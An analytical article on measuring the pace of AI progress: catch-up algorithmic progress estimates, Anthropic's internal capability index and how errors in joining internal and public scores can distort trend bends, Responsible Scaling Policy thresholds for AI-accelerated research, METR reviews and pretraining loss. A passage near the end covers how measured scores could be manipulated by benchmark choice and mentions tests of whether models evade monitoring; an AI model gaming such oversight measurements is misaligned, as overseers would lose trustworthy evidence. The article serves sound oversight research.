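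By late 2025 the website labelled estimated scores "Estimate (independent evaluation forthcoming)". That evaluation might never happen for a model that its developer had already withdrawn. Users could not determine how the company had calculated the estimates. The company's data feed, from which analysts download scores in bulk, did not clearly mark the estimates, so analysts could mix them with measured scores without knowing.

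### An estimate of 60-fold progress a year

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a late-2025 post on the forum LessWrong, relied on this feed to estimate how quickly developers learn to match an existing level of capability with less training compute, the total amount of calculation used to train a model. This rate, which the post calls catch-up algorithmic progress, differs from the rate at which better methods advance the frontier. Catching up can be easier, because developers can train a small model on a stronger model's output and already know that the target is reachable.

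The author took compute estimates from Epoch AI and capability scores from the Intelligence Index, then an average of ten tests. For each score from 5 to 65, in steps of 5, the author picked out the models that had reached it with less compute than any model before them. A line through their compute, on a logarithmic scale, gives a yearly rate of decline. These are the nine levels to which the author gave any weight:

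| Score reached | Line starts | Models on the line | Yearly fall in compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | March 2023 | 7 | 16-fold |
| 10 | March 2023 | 3 | 70-fold |
| 15 | March 2023 | 6 | 11-fold |
| 20 | March 2023 | 8 | 9-fold |
| 25 | July 2024 | 7 | 210-fold |
| 30 | December 2024 | 5 | 17-fold |
| 35 | January 2025 | 5 | 26-fold |
| 40 | January 2025 | 6 | 16-fold |
| 45 | February 2025 | 6 | 30,000-fold |

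The weighted average of the slopes is 57-fold a year, which the author rounds to 60. The median over all twelve levels with a slope is 16-fold. The author's overall judgement is 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. An older standard estimate, which covers 2012 to 2023 and only the main stage of training, is about threefold.

The headline figure depends heavily on the last row, a line that covers less than seven months. Without that row, the same weights give an average of about 25-fold. The line begins with xAI's Grok 3, which used an unusually large amount of compute. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level about a week later with far less. The author acknowledges that nobody made that much algorithmic progress in a week. A commenter suspected that Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B accounted for the whole result. The author reran the analysis without them and got a weighted average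 of 44-fold and the same median. The commenter then withdrew the claim but still thought the method unreliable.

### How the early scores enter the trend lines

All four lines that begin in March 2023 start with GPT-4. It scored 21.5, so it was probably the first model to reach 20, but surely not the first to reach 5. GPT-3.5 Turbo came out earlier and scored 8.3, but the author could not include it because it has no compute estimate. Other early models had no index score.

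Starting a trend line with too strong a model usually makes progress look faster. Suppose GPT-4 used 100 units of compute and a model released two years later reached the same low capability level with 1 unit. The compute needed to reach that level would appear to fall tenfold each year. If a model missing from the index had already reached it four months before GPT-4 with 20 units, the true rate would be about 3.6-fold a year.

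An error in an estimated score can have a similar effect, because a model joins a line only if it reaches the threshold. If GPT-4's score had been 2 points lower, the model would have dropped off the 20-point line. If it had scored 4 points higher, the 25-point line would have started 16 months earlier. The cut-offs apply to unrounded scores, so the reasoning version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with 49.9 in the data feed, missed the 50-point group even though the website rounded its score to 50.

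Yafah Edelman of Epoch AI thought the post should have covered the estimated scores in more detail, because they meant the early parts of the trend lines came from "a source we know nothing about". The author agreed that this could be significant, but replied that the scores looked generally reasonable and that the results barely changed without the older models. The median was 17-fold and the weighted average 71-fold when using only models from July 2024 onwards, most of which Artificial Analysis had tested itself.

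This check is good evidence against the suspicion that estimated scores had inflated the headline figure, but it is a weaker test than it looks. Five of the nine weighted lines, carrying 60% of the weight, already began in July 2024 or later, so the restriction could not change them. If the weights stayed the same, the average for the other four lines rose from about 15-fold to about 26-fold. The older models had therefore been lowering the estimate, and a fuller set of early models would probably have lowered it further. The check also does not show whether the old scores were right.

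Some support for fast catch-up doesn't depend on the index. The author compared two models from the Chinese developer Alibaba, Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. The newer one came out seven and a half months later, used about a tenth of the training compute and did better on the tests. That corresponds to a roughly 40-fold drop per year in the training compute needed for a given level of performance. But this is a single pair, picked because both models were near the frontier of efficiency, and the newer one also produces lengthy reasoning before answering.

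Ho and colleagues had tried nearly the same method with Epoch AI's index. Their results ranged from twofold to 400-fold, with a median of about tenfold, and they considered these too unreliable for the main part of their paper. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* still gives a wide range. It estimates that compute requirements fall several-fold a year, possibly tenfold or more, and says that relaxing some assumptions could change some estimates by almost another factor of ten.

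DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp scored 65.9 in September 2025, with an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations of training. The LessWrong post predicted that some model would reach 65 with a twentieth of that training by 29 September 2026. The commenter predicted about a thirteenth, assuming that the index would "behave reasonably regularly and predictably over the next year". On that date, the best models in the world scored about 53. Settling the question would require running the 2025 tests on recent small models, and Artificial Analysis has stopped reporting at least three of those tests.

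## Anthropic's internal index and its borrowed scores for older models

Anthropic can in principle still run its own old models on new tests, but it cannot run other companies' withdrawn models, so it uses Epoch AI's scores for those models in its internal capability index. The index therefore combines a public and a private set of results, which have little overlap.

Anthropic introduced its version of Epoch AI's index, the Anthropic ECI (AECI), in the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview. A system card is the safety report that accompanies a model. The AECI dataset covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal to Anthropic. Unlike Epoch AI, Anthropic treats each configuration of a model as a separate model, so the same model with and without step-by-step reasoning counts as two.

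Most older models and most models from other companies have only public scores, while recent Claude models have many internal ones. Anthropic says it links the two sets through a small number of overlapping evaluations and models, and it warns readers not to compare AECI scores directly with Epoch AI's.

### An error in the join

Suppose four models, A through D, come out a year apart, and each is 10 points better than the last. A has results only on public tests, C and D only on internal tests, and B on both. B's many public results fix its score at 110, so its internal results determine where the internal tests belong on the public scale.

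If the evaluator ran B on the internal tests with poor settings, and B scored 5 points lower than it should have, C would appear to be 15 points better than B instead of 10, and D would move up with C.

| Model | Year | True score | B does 5 points too badly on internal tests | B does 5 points too well on internal tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| B | 1 | 110 | 110 | 110 |
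| C | 2 | 120 | 125 | 115 |
| D | 3 | 130 | 135 | 125 |
| Fitted slope, points a year | | 10 | 12 | 8 |

C and D stay 10 points apart in every column, and nobody made a mistake in testing them. But a line with a bend at B would show progress speeding up to 1.15 times its earlier rate in the first case and slowing to 0.82 times in the second.

Having more models in B's position reduces the typical shift if their errors are independent, and four would halve it. But if the evaluator tests all of them with software that suits its own models better, they will all score too low, and averaging won't remove that error.

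The join can also stretch the scale. Suppose two linking models are 10 points apart on the public tests, but noise makes the gap between their internal results a fifth too small. The fit will then underestimate how much the internal tests respond to capability, and a true gap of 10 points between C and D will come out as 12.5.

Anthropic's trend line covers only Claude models, so the effect of an error in the join between internal and public scores depends on which scores those models have. If every Claude model on the line has enough internal scores, the error moves or stretches the whole line. This distorts comparisons with other companies' models but doesn't change the ratio of the later slope to the earlier one. If the oldest Claude models depend on public scores, the error shifts them relative to the newer ones, and the ratio changes as in the example. Anthropic doesn't list which tests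 each Claude model took.

### The bend at Claude Mythos Preview

To check whether the pace of progress had changed, Anthropic took each Claude model's best configuration, left out models that had not advanced its own frontier, and fitted a line with one bend, much as Ho and colleagues had done. It tried placing the bend at each of the three models before Mythos Preview. The slope after the bend was 1.86 to 4.3 times the slope before it, depending on the position.

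A range this wide is unsurprising because each position leaves very few models after the bend. With the latest position, the only one is Mythos Preview, which came out about two months after Claude Opus 4.6. At a steady 15 points a year, scores would rise 2.5 points in two months, so overrating Mythos Preview by 2.5 points would make the pace since Opus 4.6 appear to double. Mythos Preview's score was particularly uncertain because most of the benchmarks were too easy for it and few were near its level.

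Anthropic's error bars come from 100 refits, each using a random 80% of the benchmarks. They are probably too narrow, because a simple average varies only half as much across random subsets of that size as it would across entirely new sets of benchmarks.

Anthropic also removed whole families of benchmarks and groups of models, and says this confirmed that the ratio was relatively stable. It is more cautious in its conclusion, where it says the size of the bend varied significantly when it changed the data or method. Both statements can be true if the trend always bent upwards but by very different amounts.

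Anthropic also refitted the index at each past release date, using only the data available then, to see whether every new model had looked like a break in the trend when it appeared. This is a sensible test, since a new model's score may change as harder benchmarks arrive, but Anthropic gives no figures for the outcome. Anthropic says its greatest uncertainty is the choice of benchmarks. It used the mix its staff regularly track, and acknowledges that another reasonable mix could make Mythos Preview look stronger or weaker.

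### From a slope to a safety decision

The ratio matters because of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing the risks of its models. Under the version then in force, a model crossed one threshold if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or dramatically speed up AI progress by automating research. Anthropic's example of such a speedup is a doubling of the pace, or roughly two years of progress in one.

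Anthropic previously used a set of automated research tasks to rule out that AI was dramatically speeding up AI progress, because a model that failed them probably could not speed up research much. By April 2026 its recent models passed nearly all of the tasks, so the tasks could no longer rule this out. Anthropic can use the slope of its internal index instead. If progress as a whole has not sped up, AI cannot have sped it up dramatically. If progress has sped up, Anthropic has to investigate why.

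A ratio between 1.86 and 4.3 could not rule out a doubling, so Anthropic relied on other evidence to conclude that Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold. Staff traced the gains to human research done without much help from AI. The slope also reflected the work that produced Mythos Preview rather than the model's own later contributions. In a survey, technical staff estimated that the model made them about four times as productive on average, but Anthropic estimated that this less than doubled the overall pace of progress, partly because research also needs computing power. Early reports of major discoveries by the model turned out to be exaggerated.

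The main reason was a judgement, based on daily use, that the model was not close to replacing researchers. Anthropic was less confident in its conclusion than it had been for any earlier model. It also admitted that its most direct evidence, the interviews about where the gains came from, was the hardest to support publicly.

By the autumn, the bend was estimated from more models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the AECI of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before it, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. This ratio is sensitive to the older models, which set the early pace. A 5% lower early pace would raise the ratio to 2.0, and a 20% higher one would reduce it to 1.6. METR lists reasons to think Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow, which could make the speed-up look larger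 than it should.

The threshold applies only to the speed-up that AI causes. According to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*, METR attributed perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI. If that means 80% of the extra 0.9, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times its earlier level. Both numbers are too uncertain to say with confidence whether AI has at least doubled Anthropic's pace.

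METR and Anthropic have disagreed about one such decision. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's models of mid-July 2026 were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

### Pretraining loss as another measure of pace

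*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) compares capability indices with pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. The post, by Anthropic's chief science officer Jared Kaplan, responds to a proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Pachocki wanted each AI developer to adopt limits based on loss and other measurements, and to stay within each limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

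Loss has an advantage for long records because a developer that has kept its old models' weights can measure them all on the same text, without joining old tests to new ones. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, gives published losses going back to Claude 1: 0.313 for Claude 1 (March 2023), 0.279 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024), 0.250 for Mythos Preview (April 2026) and 0.225 for an unreleased model (November 2026).

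Here too, leaving out the models from before mid-2024 makes the recent speed-up look larger, because loss fell faster in 2023 and early 2024 than in the two years that followed. Between Mythos Preview and the November model, loss fell by 0.043 a year. That is about 2.1 times the average rate from Claude 1 to Mythos Preview, but about 2.7 times the average rate from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Mythos Preview.

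The main objection is that loss misses what reinforcement learning adds. Kaplan illustrates this with older models, for which 机器之心 gives these figures:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

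A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. A chart of loss would show no progress across the three Sonnet models over eight months. Faisal (2026) points out in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that only the shapes of the two companies' curves are comparable, because each company measures loss on its own data.

Kaplan also worries that developers could make their loss look worse with almost no downside, and that a limit on pretraining would push them towards heavier and possibly less safe reinforcement learning. Kaplan thinks an index of finished models would be harder to manipulate, because a developer would have to weaken its product or misreport the results. But a developer could lower its score more easily, without weakening anything, by choosing different benchmarks. According to Anthropic's own system card, a different reasonable choice of benchmarks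 can raise or lower a model's score.

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add a capability index, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research. If several companies shared a limit on such an index, an error in joining internal and borrowed scores could determine which company reached it first. 机器之心 reports an AECI of 179.4 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 176.4 for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Lowering Anthropic's scores by 3 points relative to other companies' would erase that gap. The comparison also favours Claude because Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal settings and OpenAI's in their public ones.

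The index also includes unreleased models only at the recent end. Kaplan's chart plots three, at August, September and November 2026. It plots released models at their release dates, although they too existed inside the company earlier. Suppose progress is a steady 15 points a year and the newest model is plotted three months before its release. From October 2025 to November 2026, the pace would then appear to be about 18.5 points a year, a false speed-up of 1.2 times. This effect is too small to explain METR's 1.9, but it may account for part of the rise from 1.7 when METR added unreleased models.

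### What outsiders can check

Anyone can repeat the general method, because Ho and colleagues published their code and Epoch AI publishes its scores. Nobody outside can reproduce the AECI without the internal results. But some models have published scores on both indices, using Epoch AI's September 2026 analysis for the public one:

| Model | Epoch AI's index | AECI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
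| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130 | 130 | 0 |
| o1 | 142.7 | 142.5 | −0.2 |
| o3 | 147.1 | 149 | +1.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 169.9 | +7.4 |

The two indices nearly agree on the older models. But from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Fable 5, Anthropic's models gained 39.9 points on the AECI and 32.5 on the public index, so progress looks 23% faster on Anthropic's index. The difference could come from an error in the join, better settings for Claude, or internal tests that reward different skills. The comparison can't distinguish between these explanations, and four models are too few to tell whether the gap widens steadily.

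The late-2025 speed-up also appears in public data. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a LessWrong thread begun in 2024) finds that the pace of Anthropic's models roughly doubled then on Epoch AI's ordinary index, which uses no internal scores. This is good evidence that the AECI's bend is not just a product of private benchmarks. But nostalgebraist disputes the cause. OpenAI's models had a similar speed-up in 2024, when reasoning models arrived, and Anthropic's may have gone through the same change a year later. A public index can't settle whether that explanation is right.

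METR saw far more, including benchmark results for unreleased models, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In the statement carried by ETV Bharat, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make the work harder for others to check, but defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies speed up.

In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic promises more permanent access. Evaluators from several independent organisations would work inside the company and monitor key metrics, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. They could test the join directly by removing each linking model in turn and refitting the index. Anthropic could also publish the number of linking models and the test results without revealing any benchmark questions.
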